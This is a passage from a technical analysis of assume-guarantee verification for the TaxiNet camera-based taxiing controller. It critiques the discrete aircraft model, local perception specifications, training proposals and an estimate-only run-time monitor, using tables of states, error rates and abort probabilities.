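Păsăreanu and colleagues then computed the estimate-only assumption for up to 101 position intervals, always with three heading intervals. They used the LTSA model checker on a MacBook Air.

| Position intervals | States of M1 | States of the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 261 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 495 | 19 | 0.10 |
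| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.40 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 |

They observe that the number of states in the assumption appears to grow linearly with MaxCTE, the number of the last position interval when counting from 0. The exact number is 3 × MaxCTE + 1. There are 3 × (MaxCTE + 1) combinations of position and heading, and the assumption has one state for each, except for two that can never occur. In those two, the aircraft is in the leftmost interval pointing right or in the rightmost interval pointing left. The assumption needs no sink state for impossible sequences of estimates, because the controller accepts every estimate at every step.

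The size of M1 follows from the same count. If n is MaxCTE, M1 has (3n + 1)(3n + 8) + 1 states, which matches all seven rows. For each of the 3n + 1 possible actuals, the model has two states before the estimate arrives, 3n + 3 that record the estimate, and three that record the command. The one additional state comes before the start. M1 therefore grows with the square of the number of intervals, mostly because it keeps estimates separate even when they lead to the same command. If it stored only the command each estimate produces, the largest M1 would have 2,409 states instead of 92,709.

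The running time is less reassuring than the size of the assumptions, because the computation took 28 times as long in the last row as in the row before it, while M1 was only four times as large. Still, 82 seconds is short for a calculation that engineers perform once, at design time, and the last row covers a network with 303 possible outputs.

But the sizes in the table fit a model in which a sideways move always covers one interval, which is about 5.3 metres with three intervals and 16 centimetres with 101. The headings stay just as coarse. The finer models therefore don't describe the same aircraft more precisely. The experiment shows that the algorithm can handle a large alphabet, but not that the assumption converges to the right one as the intervals shrink.

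### Where the model departs from the aircraft

An aircraft that is 7.9 metres to the right of the centre line and points 11 degrees to the right is in state R↑, since 11 is less than 11.66 and it therefore counts as pointing ahead. In the model, it can go straight forever without leaving the taxiway, so the assumption permits the estimate C↑ there for any number of steps. In reality, the aircraft is 0.1 metres from the limit and crosses it after travelling 0.1 / sin 11°, or about half a metre. At 5 metres per second, the taxiing speed in a TaxiNet benchmark that *SAVER* (2024) uses, this takes about a tenth of a second.

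An aircraft that starts on the centre line can get into that position without turning. If it is on the centre line and points 5 degrees to the right, it is at C↑. If the network keeps reporting C↑, the controller keeps going straight, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after about 92 metres.

The full assumption doesn't catch this. After about 31 metres, the aircraft drifts from the centre interval into the right-hand one, so its state changes from C↑ to R↑. The model has no such transition for an aircraft that goes straight, so the assumption treats the new reading as impossible and moves to the sink state, which permits every estimate from then on. The model's error therefore removes all constraints on the network just when the aircraft begins to need correct estimates. A rule that considered only the current actual state would do no better, because the table also permits the estimate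 C↑ when the actual state is R↑.

In other states the model is too pessimistic, which does not make up for the moves it leaves out elsewhere. It treats a right turn at R↑ as an immediate error, although an aircraft 2.8 metres from the line has more than 5 metres to spare. The model also leaves out speed and time. It counts a sideways move of 5.3 metres as one step, whether the aircraft points 35 degrees from the line and travels about 9 metres or points just over 11.66 degrees from it and travels about 26 metres.

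The theorem that the algorithm returns the weakest assumption still holds for the model. But the result can't be extended to the aircraft, because the model is a discrete abstraction that nobody has shown to cover the aircraft's motion. The strong guarantee that Păsăreanu and colleagues claim for arbitrary perception errors has therefore been established only for the model.

The problem seems to come from using one set of intervals for both actuals and estimates. Pasareanu explains that the controller's logic dictated these intervals. That is the right criterion for estimates, because the difference between two estimates doesn't matter if the controller responds to both in the same way. But actuals change according to the laws of motion, which don't depend on the controller's boundaries.

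Even for estimates, the intervals are correct only if the real controller has just three commands. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes a version of the aircraft whose steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the estimated position and θ the estimated heading. The estimates "2.8 metres, 0 degrees" and "7.9 metres, 11 degrees" are both R↑, but this formula gives the second a steering angle about five times as large.

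Păsăreanu and colleagues know that their model is simple. In *Closed-loop Analysis*, which uses similar dynamics with five position intervals, they leave continuous behaviour to future work and plan to validate finer models through hardware simulations. Two years later, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) still analysed a discretised version of the aircraft.

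### What a sound model would require

A discrete model is sound if it contains everything the real aircraft can do. Let s and s′ be two of its states, each of which stands for many exact positions and headings, and let c be a command. The model must meet two conditions:

- If any aircraft in s can be in s′ one step after command c, the model has a transition from s to s′ under c.
- If any aircraft in s can break a limit at any moment during that step, the model has a transition from s to the error state under c.

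Every run of the real aircraft then has a counterpart in the model, so if the model is safe, the aircraft is too. The reverse doesn't hold, because the model may also contain runs that no real aircraft can perform. In *Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues use finite abstractions of infinite systems in this way and refine them when the result is inconclusive.

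The smallest repair that would make the TaxiNet model sound is to let an aircraft that points ahead and goes straight either stay in its interval or drift into a neighbouring one, so that at L or R it may drift off the taxiway. Everything else stays as published. The only safe command is then a left turn at R↑ and a right turn at L↑. The full assumption therefore forbids 30 of the 63 pairs instead of 24, though a perfectly accurate network still satisfies it.

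The estimate-only assumption performs much worse. After one estimate of C↑, the aircraft may be at L↑, C↑ or R↑. Going straight could take it off either side, turning left could take it off the left, and turning right could take it off the right, so the assumption forbids all nine estimates. A monitor based on it would stop a perfect network at its second image. A network could continue indefinitely only if its estimates never made the controller go straight while the aircraft pointed ahead, which would make the aircraft weave from side to side.

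Even this repaired model isn't sound. R↑ also includes an aircraft that is one centimetre from the limit and points 11 degrees outwards. It crosses the limit after 5 centimetres, before any turn can take effect. A sound model would therefore have an error transition for all three commands at R↑ and, by the same argument, at R→, L↑ and L←. From C↑, every command can take some aircraft into one of these four states. Going straight does so for an aircraft that is near the boundary of the centre interval and points slightly outwards. A left turn does so for an aircraft already close to the left-hand interval, and a right turn for one close to the right-hand interval. With nine states, a network that must answer every image therefore has no safe estimate even at the start. The 2023 algorithm would still return an automaton, but the perception component could satisfy it only by ceasing to give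 estimates.

This result comes from the width of the intervals and doesn't show that the aircraft is impossible to control. The intervals are so wide that aircraft in no danger share a state with aircraft that no controller can save. With narrower intervals, the states where no controller can save the aircraft shrink to a strip along each edge of the taxiway, wider for aircraft that point further outwards. The strip's width also depends on the speed, the turning rate and the time between commands. At 5 metres per second and one command per second, an aircraft pointing 11.66 degrees outwards moves about a metre sideways before the controller can respond again, and one pointing 35 degrees outwards moves nearly 3 metres. A useful model therefore has to divide the headings as finely as the positions, which the scaling experiment didn't do.

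Other researchers have analysed the aircraft's continuous motion directly. *Scalable Surrogate Verification* replaces its non-linear equations with linear ones plus a margin that covers the difference, a technique called conservative linearisation. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) drops the earlier assumption that the controller runs exactly once a second. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) defines failure by the aircraft's exact position and uses a flight simulator to look for camera images that drive the aircraft off the runway. These studies model the motion more faithfully, but they no longer consider the worst case for perception, because the first two replace the camera with a neural network trained to generate images and the third relies on images from the simulator.

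### Assume-guarantee methods for continuous motion

An aircraft that moves smoothly while its controller switches between separate commands is a hybrid system, one that combines continuous and discrete change. Researchers often model such systems as hybrid automata, which have a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equations, and can jump from one mode to another. Păsăreanu and colleagues believe they can extend their method to hybrid automata. They cite earlier work that Păsăreanu co-authored on generating assumptions for such systems, *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement Meets Hybrid Systems* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2014).

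Bogomolov and colleagues' introductory example is a plant whose position x increases at speed v. Every ten seconds the controller chooses a speed of 1, 2 or 3, and the task is to prove that x doesn't reach 4,000 within 1,000 seconds. A model checker that follows every choice has to consider 3¹⁰⁰ branches. They merge the controller's three locations into one in which v may take any value from 1 to 3. If x starts at 0, it can't exceed 3,000 in that time, so the checker can prove the property without distinguishing the three choices.

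In this method the merged controller is the assumption. Merging only adds behaviour, so the real controller satisfies the assumption, and the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule needs no separate proof. To keep this true for more complicated equations, the method gives the merged location the convex hull of the original behaviours, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The program then checks whether the plant is safe under the assumption. If it finds a path to an error, it tests whether the original controller could also take that path. If not, it splits a merged location and tries again. Every split adds a location, so in the worst case the procedure ends with the original controller.

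Bogomolov and colleagues tested the method on networks of tanks and channels with 17 to 21 continuous variables. It was faster than analysing the original system in 33 of 36 cases. In one of these, the time fell from 609 seconds to 158. In the worst case, the program refined the assumption seven times, and the time rose from 707 seconds to 2,159. They prove the method sound, so if it reports that a system is safe, no error is reachable. But an error path it reports may not correspond to an actual trajectory, because the general problem is undecidable for these systems.

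The method would give TaxiNet an abstraction that provably contains the aircraft's continuous motion, which its current model lacks. The method applies to affine dynamics, in which rates of change are linear functions of the variables plus bounded inputs. The aircraft's sideways speed depends on the sine of its heading, so an analyst would have to linearise that relationship conservatively before applying the method.

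A more serious difficulty is that the method needs an existing component, both to simplify into an assumption and to check whether an error path is real. For TaxiNet, that component would be the camera and the network, which the worst-case approach leaves unmodelled. One could start by assuming that perception may report anything, but there would be no model to test the first error path against. Even with a model, the method returns an assumption that is sufficient for safety and true of the component, but not the weakest such assumption. The 2014 work is therefore a less direct foundation for the extension than Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (2025) avoids building the combined automaton of all components while searching for error paths, but it also starts from a model of every component.

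Alternatively, an analyst could use tools for continuous systems only to construct M1, then apply the 2023 algorithm. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), earlier work on the taxiing aircraft divided the initial states into 128 × 128 cells. With 16,384 cells and three commands, the analyst would need to compute 49,152 sets of states that the aircraft can reach in one step. The algorithm could use this table without modification, since it already allows an action to have several outcomes. The full assumption would need at most four states per cell plus the sink, about 65,500 in all, because every actual identifies the aircraft's cell. The estimate-only assumption lacks this information and could be exponentially larger, so its size can't be inferred from the seven small assumptions in the scaling experiment.

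## How does the assumption become a specification for the network?

Developers usually train and test perception networks on single images, comparing the network's estimate for each image with a label that gives the true position and heading. The order of the images doesn't matter. The full assumption for the taxiing aircraft is an automaton, so checking an estimate against it generally requires the whole history of true values and estimates, which a single labeled image doesn't contain.

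Păsăreanu and colleagues note that images from simulated runs already come in sequence. A tester could run a network on these images and check whether its estimates form a trace of the estimate-only assumption. They expect this to be easy, but the test is valid only if the same network steered the aircraft during the run. Suppose a pilot starts on the centre line, turns right and then turns left, so that the three images show C↑, R→ and R↑. A perfect network reports these states. The estimate-only assumption, however, tracks where the aircraft would be if the estimates had steered it. After C↑ the controller would have gone straight, and after R→ it would have turned left, putting the aircraft at L←. The estimate R↑ would then cause a second left turn and break the heading limit. The assumption therefore rejects the third estimate, although all three are correct.

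### From error transitions to single-step rules

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore extract "local specifications", rules about a single image and its label. Their algorithm starts from the automaton that still contains the error state and has no sink yet.

1. Find every state q with a transition to the error state. All these transitions carry estimates, because the main algorithm has already propagated errors back over the actuals.
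2. Collect the estimates on these transitions in a set E. Let E′ be the set of all other estimates.
3. For every transition into q, read off its label, which is some actual a′, and add the rule below.

> s = a′ ⇒ s_est ∈ E′

Here s is the true state and s_est is the network's estimate. The third step relies on actuals and estimates alternating, so that any transition into a state where an estimate comes next carries an actual.

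In the taxiing automaton, the state called Q3 has error transitions for six estimates: L←, L↑, L→, C←, C↑ and R←. That leaves E′ = {C→, R↑, R→}. The only transition into Q3 carries the actual R→, so the rule is

> s = R→ ⇒ s_est ∈ {C→, R↑, R→}.

To apply the rule to TaxiNet's numerical outputs, one replaces each name with its intervals. If the aircraft is really 2.7 to 8 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network may give any of these answers:

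| Reported position (metres) | Reported heading (degrees) |
|---|---|
| −2.7 to 2.7 | 11.66 to 35 |
| 2.7 to 8 | −11.67 to 11.66 |
| 2.7 to 8 | 11.66 to 35 |

This is different from a limit on the size of the error. If the aircraft is at 7.9 metres and 34 degrees, the answer "−2.6 metres, 12 degrees" is wrong by 10.5 metres and 22 degrees, but it is acceptable because the controller still turns left. If the aircraft is at 2.8 metres and 12 degrees, the answer "2.6 metres, 11.6 degrees" is almost right, but it breaks the rule because it makes the controller go straight.

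The algorithm produces six rules for the taxiing aircraft, one for each actual state in which some estimate is forbidden. It produces no rule for C↑, where every estimate is safe, or for L→ and R←, which the model can't reach. A test image from L→ would therefore pass whatever the network estimated. This is risky because a real aircraft correcting its course from the left-hand edge may well pass through L→.

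### Sufficient but not necessary

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that if the perception side meets all the local specifications, it also satisfies the full assumption. The assume-guarantee rule then implies that the modelled system is safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the perception side meets every rule but can still perform a trace that the full assumption forbids. The trace ends with an estimate, since only estimates lead to the error state. Just before that estimate, the automaton was in some state q, which it had entered on an actual a′. The algorithm produced a rule for the pair (q, a′) that excludes every estimate leading from q to the error state, so the perception side has broken that rule, which contradicts the supposition.

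This argument has a small gap at the first estimate, because the vehicle starts in its initial state rather than entering it from another. If that state were dangerous and the vehicle could never return to it, the algorithm would produce no rule for the first estimate. TaxiNet isn't affected, since every estimate is safe at C↑. For other systems, engineers could add the missing rule by hand.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a local specification applies to every image with a given label, whatever came before it. For example, the earlier network that reports L→ for every image satisfies the full assumption, since the modelled aircraft never leaves the centre line. The local specifications are stricter, which is welcome in this case. The network violates the one for R→ by reporting L→ for a photograph taken at R→, and it also violates the one for L←.

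The specification can be too strict when an actual doesn't fully determine the vehicle's state. Suppose the actuals recorded only the aircraft's position, not its heading. The automaton could still infer the heading from the history, so it would have separate states for an aircraft in the centre that points left, ahead or right. It would enter all three on the same actual, "centre". The algorithm would produce one rule that allows going straight or turning left, and another that allows going straight or turning right. A network would have to satisfy both, so only estimates that make the controller go straight would pass. A perfect network would fail when it reported C←, although it satisfies the full assumption. Engineers therefore need labels detailed enough to determine which commands are safe.

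The rules can also reveal that a requirement is unsatisfiable. If every estimate leads from q to the error state, E′ is empty, and no network that must output an estimate can satisfy the rule. In the assumption produced by the 2023 algorithm, this problem appears only as a state with no permitted estimates, which is easier to overlook.

### How the specification differs from accuracy

The appendix to the 2023 paper lists how often TaxiNet reports each interval, based on the 11,108 test images. When the aircraft is in the right-hand interval, the network reports "right" 60.2% of the time and "centre" 39.8%. When the aircraft points right, it reports "right" 51.6% of the time, "ahead" 37.7% and "left" 10.7%. The paper's model draws the two outputs separately, which treats their errors as independent. At R→, the chances of the three acceptable estimates are then

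- R→, which is exactly right: 0.602 × 0.516 = 0.311
- R↑: 0.602 × 0.377 = 0.227
- C→: 0.398 × 0.516 = 0.205

The network is exactly right about 31% of the time but meets the specification about 74% of the time. At L↑, it is exactly right in 0.319 × 0.675 = 22% of cases. The only forbidden estimate it gives there is C→, with probability 0.681 × 0.021 = 1.4%, so it meets the specification about 99% of the time. The table gives the results for all seven states. The paper does not report these percentages, but they follow from its error rates by the same kind of calculation.

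| Actual | Exactly right | Within the specification |
|---|---|---|
| C↑ | 65% | 100% |
| C→ | 50% | 90% |
| C← | 92% | 99.8% |
| R↑ | 41% | 88% |
| L↑ | 22% | 99% |
| R→ | 31% | 74% |
| L← | 31% | 97% |

Accuracy predicts compliance poorly here. The network is equally accurate at L← and R→, but it breaks the specification about nine times as often at R→. It tends to estimate headings as further left than they are. At the left-hand edge this does little harm, because the controller still turns right, but at the right-hand edge it often prevents the left turn the aircraft needs. A developer who knew only the average accuracy would have no reason to collect more images from R→ than from L↑, where the network is wrong more often.

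The figure for R→ depends heavily on the two errors being independent. If the individual error rates hold but the errors tend to occur together or apart, compliance could be anywhere from 52% to 89%. At L↑, it could range only from 98% to 100%.

The flaw in the aircraft model matters more. If the model allows an aircraft that points ahead to drift sideways, only a right turn is safe at L↑ and only a left turn at R↑. With the same error rates, compliance then falls from 99% to 52% at L↑ and from 88% to 43% at R↑. Much of the controller's apparent tolerance of mistakes therefore comes from the coarse aircraft model.

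Even by the published figures, TaxiNet falls far short of satisfying the assumption. At R→, it gives a forbidden estimate about a quarter of the time, and every such estimate causes a violation in the next step. Watson and colleagues object that contracts for individual components can't quantify how safe the system is when a component fails to meet them. A compliance rate of 74% in one state doesn't quantify that either, because the danger also depends on how often the aircraft reaches that state.

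### Testing, training and requirements

Local specifications are easiest to use in testing. A tester needs only labelled images, in any order, and an image counts as a failure only if the estimate lies outside the tolerated set. This distinction between hazardous and benign misperceptions had already appeared in *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components in automated driving and seeks to limit the probability of crashes caused by hazardous misperceptions. The extraction algorithm adds a way to compute which mistakes are hazardous, at least for a finite model.

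Păsăreanu and colleagues also propose relaxing the training target. Training normally penalises every difference between the estimate and the label. They would instead accept any estimate in the tolerated set, and they suggest that this freedom could lead to a better network. They don't give a formula for the penalty. For a network that assigns a probability to each of the nine states, one could penalise the probability assigned to states outside the tolerated set.

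TaxiNet outputs two numbers instead, which makes the task harder. At R→, the outputs (−2 metres, 13 degrees) and (7 metres, −10 degrees) are both acceptable, but their average, (2.5 metres, 1.5 degrees), lies in C↑ and is forbidden. A network that averages acceptable answers, as networks trained on numerical targets often do, could therefore output an unacceptable one.

Another proposal is to train the network on unlabelled images of real taxiing, using the estimate-only assumption in place of labels. This is the least convincing of the proposals. If a pilot steered the aircraft, the assumption can reject correct estimates, as in the example at the start. A network can also satisfy the assumption without learning anything, by always reporting L→. At most, the assumption could supplement a set of labelled images.

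The industrial partner already uses the local specifications to help elicit requirements for the network, the only use that Păsăreanu and colleagues report as under way. Such requirements are usually hard to obtain, but engineers can read and discuss six rules without knowing anything about the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues add that the rules can support sensitivity analysis, which examines how changes in the network's output affect the system. Under the rule for R→, for example, an error of half a degree can matter near 11.66 degrees, while much larger errors elsewhere do not.

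Specifications can also come from existing software. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) introduces SpecTRA, a program that derives them from patterns in the behaviour of reference algorithms that experts trust. Its specifications for neural networks that choose the quality of streamed video or control congestion in computer networks exposed previously unknown vulnerabilities. But SpecTRA requires a trustworthy algorithm for the same task, and its specifications describe how such algorithms behave rather than what a system-level safety property requires.

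### What training experiments have found so far

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained or tested a network against local specifications from a weakest assumption. Păsăreanu and three colleagues left this to future work in a 2023 paper, and she still listed assumption-guided training as future work in her lecture that year. The survey by Mitra and colleagues, which all four helped to write, repeats that the local specifications can be used for training and testing but reports no results. The claim that relaxed training would produce a better network is therefore untested.

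The closest evidence comes from researchers who trained networks with the safety of the whole system in mind but without extracting an assumption. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculate the risk ρ(s, ε) of making error ε in state s. The risk is the average future cost over the worst outcomes, and a parameter α determines how small a share of the outcomes counts. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, and at α = 1 only the worst sequence of later errors counts. They then train the network with the loss function

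> L_R(s, ŝ) = L(s, ŝ) + λ ρ(s, ŝ − s),

where ŝ is the estimate, L is the usual penalty for inaccuracy and λ sets the weight of the risk.

They first tested this on a pendulum that a controller keeps upright using camera images. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians, reporting 0.4 is fairly harmless because the controller still pushes in the right direction. Reporting 0 is an equally large error, but it makes the controller do nothing. With 10,000 training images, the risk term raised the average time to failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. In a second test with only 50 training examples, a network trained on examples from all states equally lasted 152 steps on average. When they concentrated the examples in states where an error would raise the risk most, the network lasted all 500 steps in every trial. For a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to detect and avoid other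 aircraft, their methods reduced the risk of collision by up to 37%.

The risk function can also penalise mistakes that the local specifications allow. At C↑, the specification allows the estimate L← because a right turn from there isn't yet a violation. But that turn takes the aircraft to R→, where one more mistake causes an accident. Unlike the worst-case method, the risk function requires a model of how often the network makes errors.

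In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an object-detection network for a simulated car. They wrote four rules for the car: avoid collisions, keep enough distance, don't brake unnecessarily and keep moving when the road is clear. One version of the network learned from the accuracy of its detections, one from violations of the four rules, and one from both. All three trained only in clear weather. The table shows their total violation scores in new scenarios; lower scores are better.

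| Training signal | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 105.6 | 479.3 |
| Safety rules only | 76.5 | 129.4 |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 |

The safety rules clearly helped, especially in fog. But Fan and colleagues report single totals without uncertainty ranges, so the small difference between the first and third versions in clear weather may be due to chance.

One can also leave the network as it is and correct its output. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use perception contracts, which also map each true state to a set of estimates. They invert this mapping to infer which true states could have produced an estimate, and let the controller respond to the riskiest of them. This kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated driving scenarios that had been unsafe.

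### What a tolerant network may lose

If a network is trained only to stay within the tolerated set, nothing in the training favours accurate outputs over other tolerated ones. For the taxiing aircraft, a network can satisfy all six rules with only two outputs, reporting R→ when the aircraft is at R→, R↑ or C→, and L← when it is anywhere else. The controller then never goes straight. From C↑, the aircraft turns right to R→, left to R↑, left again to C← and right to C↑, then repeats the cycle. The modelled aircraft meets both safety properties and stays on the taxiway forever, but it would be useless at an airport because it weaves from the centre to the right-hand edge and back every four steps.

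One remedy is to add the missing requirement to the property before computing the assumption. The algorithm can handle only safety properties, so engineers must restate "the aircraft eventually settles on the centre line" as "it reaches the centre line within ten steps and then stays there". This works only for requirements that they think of beforehand. The network's output may also feed other systems, such as a pilot's display, that no model of the controller includes.

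The specification also depends on the controller. The three estimates allowed at R→ are interchangeable only because this controller turns left after each of them. A controller that steers in proportion to the estimated position and heading would produce a different steering angle for each estimate. If engineers switched to such a controller, a network trained only to meet the old specification might need retraining, though an accurate one could probably stay in use.

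The experiment by Fan and colleagues provides some evidence on how much such training reduces accuracy. Their safety rules covered only objects in the car's own lane travelling in the same direction. In clear weather, the network trained only on the rules identified 84% of these objects correctly, against 54% for the network trained only on accuracy. It was less accurate on all other objects, at 58% against 66%. This is the kind of loss described in the objection, and those other objects would include a pedestrian about to step into the lane. But at all three levels of fog tested, the network trained on the rules was more accurate on the other objects too, so the loss isn't inevitable.

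Training on both signals avoided the loss in clear weather, with 78% for objects in the lane and 68% for the others, but it also gave up most of the safety gain there, according to the violation scores. Corso and colleagues make the same compromise by keeping the ordinary accuracy term in their loss function. For local specifications, this compromise would mean penalising every error a little and forbidden estimates heavily, which seems wiser than treating all tolerated estimates as equally good.

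### Dividing one assumption between several sensors

Many vehicles combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The weakest assumption then applies to the two together, but separate teams may develop them, and each team would need its own specification. Păsăreanu and colleagues list dividing the assumption into separate specifications as future work, as does Păsăreanu's lecture.

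A single perception component has one weakest assumption, but with two components there is generally no single best way to divide the assumption between them. Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its lidar reports an obstacle. The car is safe exactly when every obstacle is detected by at least one of them. We could require the camera to detect everything and the lidar nothing, or the reverse. Neither division is weaker than the other, and requiring both sensors to detect everything is much stricter than safety requires. If there are n kinds of situation and each is assigned to one sensor, there are 2ⁿ divisions, and none can be relaxed for one sensor without requiring more of the other.

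A sensible way to divide the assumption between sensors would follow their strengths. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs a camera-based detector and a lidar-based detector separately on the same scenes and sorts the results by whether both, only the camera, only the lidar, or neither detects the object. The number of laser pulses returning from an object and its resolution in the camera image fall with distance at different rates, so the best division may change with range. Objects that neither sensor detects violate the joint assumption, however engineers divide it.

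Engineers could also first fix what the lidar must do, extend M1 with a model of that behaviour and of how the car combines the two sensors, and then compute the weakest assumption for the camera. Pacti, a tool that Mitra and colleagues describe, supports a similar calculation, called the quotient. It derives the contract that perception must meet from a contract for the whole system and one for the controller. In either case, the camera's specification is the least demanding one only for the lidar requirement that the engineers chose first. If they require too little from the lidar, the camera's specification may be one that no network can meet.

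## Can the assumption guard a deployed system that does not know its true state?

TaxiNet gives a forbidden estimate about a quarter of the time when the aircraft is at R→, according to its published error rates. Better training may lower that rate but is unlikely to bring it to zero. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also propose a run-time monitor, a program that checks the network's estimates during operation and triggers a fail-safe action, such as stopping the aircraft, as soon as they violate the assumption.

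In her lecture, Pasareanu presents monitoring as the way to meet the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule when nobody can prove that the network satisfies the assumption. If the monitor blocks every forbidden estimate before it reaches the controller, the network and monitor together satisfy the assumption by construction.

The monitor can't normally use the full assumption, because the aircraft doesn't know its true position and heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that other sensors may sometimes supply these values. When they don't, the paper uses a stricter assumption that depends only on the estimates.

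### One accepted sequence and one rejected

The monitor has one state for each of the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. It starts in the state for C↑ and changes state with each estimate. The table shows its states over four images.

| Image | Estimate | Resulting command | Monitor's next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L↑ | turn right | R→ |
| 2 | R→ | turn left | R↑ |
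| 3 | R↑ | turn left | C← |
| 4 | C← | turn right | C↑ |

The aircraft is on the centre line, so the first estimate is wrong. The monitor accepts it because one right turn from the centre line breaks neither limit. The other three estimates are correct and bring the aircraft back to the line.

Suppose the network outputs L↑ and then C↑, the two mistakes that caused an accident in the earlier example. The monitor is in the state for R→ when the second estimate arrives, so it rejects C↑ and triggers the fail-safe action. It would have accepted C↑ at the first image. The monitor rejects an estimate only because of the command that would follow, without examining the image.

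### How often the monitor stops the aircraft

A monitor that stopped the aircraft at every image would be safe but useless, so Păsăreanu and colleagues measured their monitor's permissiveness with PRISM, a model checker that computes the probabilities of events in systems with random behaviour. They rebuilt the controller and the dynamics in PRISM and replaced the camera and network with a probabilistic abstraction, which draws an estimate for each true state according to the error rates measured on the 11,108 test images. In the model, the monitor checks each estimate before the controller uses it, and a forbidden estimate leads to an abort state that the model cannot leave.

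PRISM confirmed that the monitored model satisfies both safety properties. This helps confirm that the assumption was computed correctly, but it can't reveal errors in the simplified dynamics, because the PRISM model and the assumption both use them.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then used PRISM to compute P=?[F(Q = −1)], the probability that the monitor eventually reaches the abort state, −1, for two versions of the network with different accuracy. As the number of steps grows, the probability tends to 1 for both, but much more slowly for the more accurate network.

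One can use the published error rates, which are for one network only, to calculate how quickly the probability grows. Like the PRISM model, this calculation treats all errors as independent.

| Images processed | Probability that the monitor has stopped the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 50 | 97% |

On average, the monitor stops the aircraft at about the fifteenth image, or after about 15 seconds at one image per second. About 93% of the stops happen in the right-hand interval. The network often reports that the aircraft points left when it points straight ahead, which makes the controller turn right. The network then often fails to report the heading that would bring the aircraft back.

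If the network can make a forbidden estimate from wherever the aircraft is, perhaps after a few other errors, it will almost certainly do so at some point in an unlimited run, so a probability that tends to 1 does not by itself mean the monitor is bad. How fast the probability grows is more informative. Halving every error rate in the calculation raises the average from 15 images to about 72. The gain is more than proportional because, from the centre line, at least two errors have to combine before the monitor intervenes.

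In the model, these stops are not false alarms either. The past estimates determine exactly where the modelled aircraft is, so the monitor rejects an estimate only if the next command would break a limit. The probabilities in the table are therefore also the probabilities that the same aircraft without a monitor would violate one of the safety properties. No safe monitor could let this network run any longer without changing its estimates or commands. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the quality of the network than about the strictness of the assumption, because the model leaves out the uncertainty about the aircraft's position that would make the assumption strict.

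### The monitor works by dead reckoning

The estimate-only monitor tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, the way a navigator calculates a ship's position from a known starting point and a record of its course and speed. It starts with the aircraft at C↑, derives a command from each estimate and calculates where that command takes the aircraft. The estimates L↑ and C← lead to the same state because both produce a right turn. The monitor never uses an estimate as evidence of where the aircraft is.

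This works in the published model because the starting state is known and every command has exactly one outcome. But under those conditions the aircraft wouldn't need a camera, because it could drive straight ahead from C↑ and stay on the line forever. A real aircraft needs a camera because wind, a sloping surface or uneven brakes push it away from its calculated position, and the monitor can't detect any of this.

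Suppose the aircraft is driving straight at C↑ when a gust not included in the model pushes it to R→. The monitor is still in the state for C↑, where it permits every estimate. If the network outputs C↑, as TaxiNet does for about 15% of images taken at R→, the controller keeps the aircraft straight and it leaves the taxiway without an alarm.

### What a single gust does to the monitor

The obvious remedy is to add the gust to the model. The following example, which is not in the paper, does this by changing only one transition in the published dynamics. When the aircraft goes straight from C↑, it may now end up at C↑, as before, or at R→.

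Neither outcome breaks a limit, so the full assumption still forbids the same 24 pairs of actual and estimated values. A perfect network still satisfies the assumption.

The estimate-only assumption changes completely. After one straight step, the aircraft may be at C↑, where all three commands are safe, or at R→, where only a left turn is safe. The monitor can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to forbid every estimate that doesn't produce a left turn, which leaves only C→, R↑ and R→. The table shows what happens to a perfect network.

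| Image | What happened before it | True state and estimate | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | C↑ | accepts |
| 2 | straight step, no gust | C↑ | rejects |
| 2 | straight step with a gust | R→ | accepts |

The monitor stops a perfect network at its second image exactly when nothing has gone wrong. If there was a gust, the run lasts only one image longer. The left turn that follows would take the aircraft from C↑ to L← or from R→ to R↑. Only a right turn is safe at L←, but a right turn is an error at R↑, so none of the nine possible third estimates is safe in both cases, and the monitor rejects them all.

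The monitor therefore stops any network whose estimates ever make the controller go straight from C↑. The estimates of the weaving network that satisfied all six local specifications never do this, so the monitor lets that network run indefinitely but stops the perfect network.

A transition system includes possible transitions without their probabilities, so a gust that occurs once in a million steps has the same effect as one that occurs every other step. The monitor can miss an accident if engineers leave the gust out, but it can't let the aircraft taxi normally if they include it.

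Narrower intervals would delay the problem. If each step can shift the aircraft by up to 10 centimetres to either side, its possible positions cover the full 16-metre width of the taxiway after 80 steps. Steering shifts this range sideways but doesn't generally narrow it. Only a measurement can narrow it, and in the worst case the network's estimates can't serve as measurements, because any estimate may occur in any state.

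In the gust example, a reliable independent sensor that shows only whether the aircraft points left, ahead or right would be enough to reveal whether a gust had occurred, because C↑ and R→ differ in heading. An assumption expressed in estimates and measured headings would let the perfect network continue, but its guarantee would depend on the sensor as well as on the models of the controller and the dynamics.

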